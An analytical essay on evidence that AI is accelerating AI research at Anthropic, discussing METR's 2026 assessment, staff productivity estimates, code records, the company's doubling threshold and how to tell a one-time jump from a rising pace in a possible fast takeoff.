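Other causes were probably more important in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company can hire repeatedly or make several breakthroughs in a row.

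Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, by clicking on emoji.

Earlier surveys at the company had similar problems. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the way the company framed its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what Anthropic's staff had estimated and how long they had spent on their answers. Programmers in METR's early 2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them, which is another reason to treat such estimates with caution.

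Even if the answers were accurate, we could not infer from them how fast the company's models improve. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result. The extra work may also be less valuable. If AI lets someone draw eight charts in the time one used to take, the eighth chart is probably worth less than the first. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only a factor of 1.4 to 2.

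Code records, which don't rely on memory, show that Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI can easily write more lines than a task needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

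AI could plausibly have sped up the research by making experiments quicker to set up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI writing the code, they tried far more ideas. This supports METR's view that AI contributed a lot, but it doesn't show whether the share is 80% or, say, 50%.

### Autonomous work and bottlenecks

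AI mostly accelerated research at Anthropic by helping people, who still directed the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life", early hints that it might soon do so.

AI progress could speed up further. If people still have to approve each step, a faster AI spends more of its time waiting for them. An AI that could run a whole line of research alone would remove that wait, at least for work that doesn't depend on decisions elsewhere in the company.

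METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence that any would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details.

The finding about experiments supports the case for a software intelligence explosion, because the formal models' results depend heavily on whether researchers would run out of chips. But Anthropic's supply of computing power was still growing during the assessment, and in a software intelligence explosion that supply would be fixed.

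### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

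Whether the figure was above two mattered particularly to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

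In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

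The exact date hardly matters for forecasting a takeoff, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and nothing in AI research suddenly changes at 2.

### Earlier signs of acceleration

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing most of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of capability started to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived. Companies had developed these models using a new training method.

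This faster pace might last only as long as the new method keeps producing gains. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then returned to their earlier pace. If the earlier doubling time was seven months, horizons would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend. AI would then stay two years ahead of that trend without gaining further on it. The essay's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.

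People had a similar dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Its gain on the company's index was equivalent to more than eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Some people saw this as the start of an AI-driven acceleration. Others thought the gain came from training a much larger model, after a period in which Anthropic's models had been smaller than the long-term trend in computation would predict. The next Opus model stayed close to the older trend, which supported the second view.

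At first, a single jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change in pace. Suppose scores normally rise by one point a month. If one model jumps eight points ahead and normal progress then resumes, the total gain after eight months is 16 points, the same as if the pace had doubled. After 16 months, the gain is 24 points with the jump and 32 with the doubled pace.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise normal progress, but that a lasting change fits the data better once unreleased models are included. The theory that Anthropic was catching up on model size also relied on outsiders' guesses about training computation, which Kaplan says are usually too high.

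Revenue growth can also mislead, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no company's own growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if two companies start with sales of 10 and 1 and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined sales grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

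In October 2026, Todd also scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

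These errors show that forecasters should expect faster progress than they used to, but not necessarily that progress is accelerating. Forecasters who assume too slow a pace will keep underestimating progress even if the real pace is steady. METR's result is more direct evidence of acceleration because it compares Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace. The result also surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

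### A faster pace and a rising pace

In a fast takeoff, the pace of progress has to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough, though it is a large change. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, every ten years of progress at the old rate would take five. The table shows how long progress would take in three cases, all starting from twice the old pace.

| What happens to the pace | First ten years of progress | Next ten years of progress |
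|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old pace | 60 months | 60 months |
| Doubles every year | 26 months | 10 months |
| Doubles every three months | 12 months | 3 months |

Of the three rows, only the bottom one soon looks like a fast takeoff, and even there the pace doesn't become extreme until most of the first year has passed. METR's result is an average over a year, so it fits the start of any of the three.

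The gains from one model to the next would help tell them apart. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months and used to gain 2 points each time. The next table shows three ways five new models could gain 20 points in total, twice the old pace on average.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Steady doubled pace | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
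| Rising pace | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

If AI is speeding up its own development, each new model should bring a larger gain than the last, or a similar gain in less time. This pattern would be stronger evidence that AI is the cause if computing power and staff were growing no faster than before and AI were doing a larger share of the research each time. Larger gains that followed a sudden increase in hiring would be much weaker evidence.

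Real scores are too noisy to show this pattern quickly. If every score could be wrong by one point in either direction, a true gain of 4 points could look like anything from 2 to 6. Scores from two or three models would not be enough to tell a steady pace from a rising one. Researchers should also check the trend in time horizons, since a one-point gain may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the index.

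Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration was at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5, and METR's was 1.9. Each is an average since late 2025, so the later figures could be higher because progress sped up again or because extra models made the doubling easier to see. METR mentions a recent rise in some growth rates, which would be better evidence that progress sped up again, but the public can't examine it.

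Any such pattern would also appear late because, as METR (2026) wrote in July, researchers can observe an acceleration in capabilities only after a model already has them. If the pace were doubling every three months, it would rise another 16-fold while researchers waited a year for a clear trend. Other indicators, such as the share of experiments that AI runs without help, give earlier warning but are harder to convert into a rate of progress.

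Anthropic's planned delays will make its next results harder to interpret. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on 30 November the company announced it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. The article objects that nobody outside the company can verify the delay. If Anthropic's progress slows in early 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether AI research has become harder unless they know how long its researchers waited.
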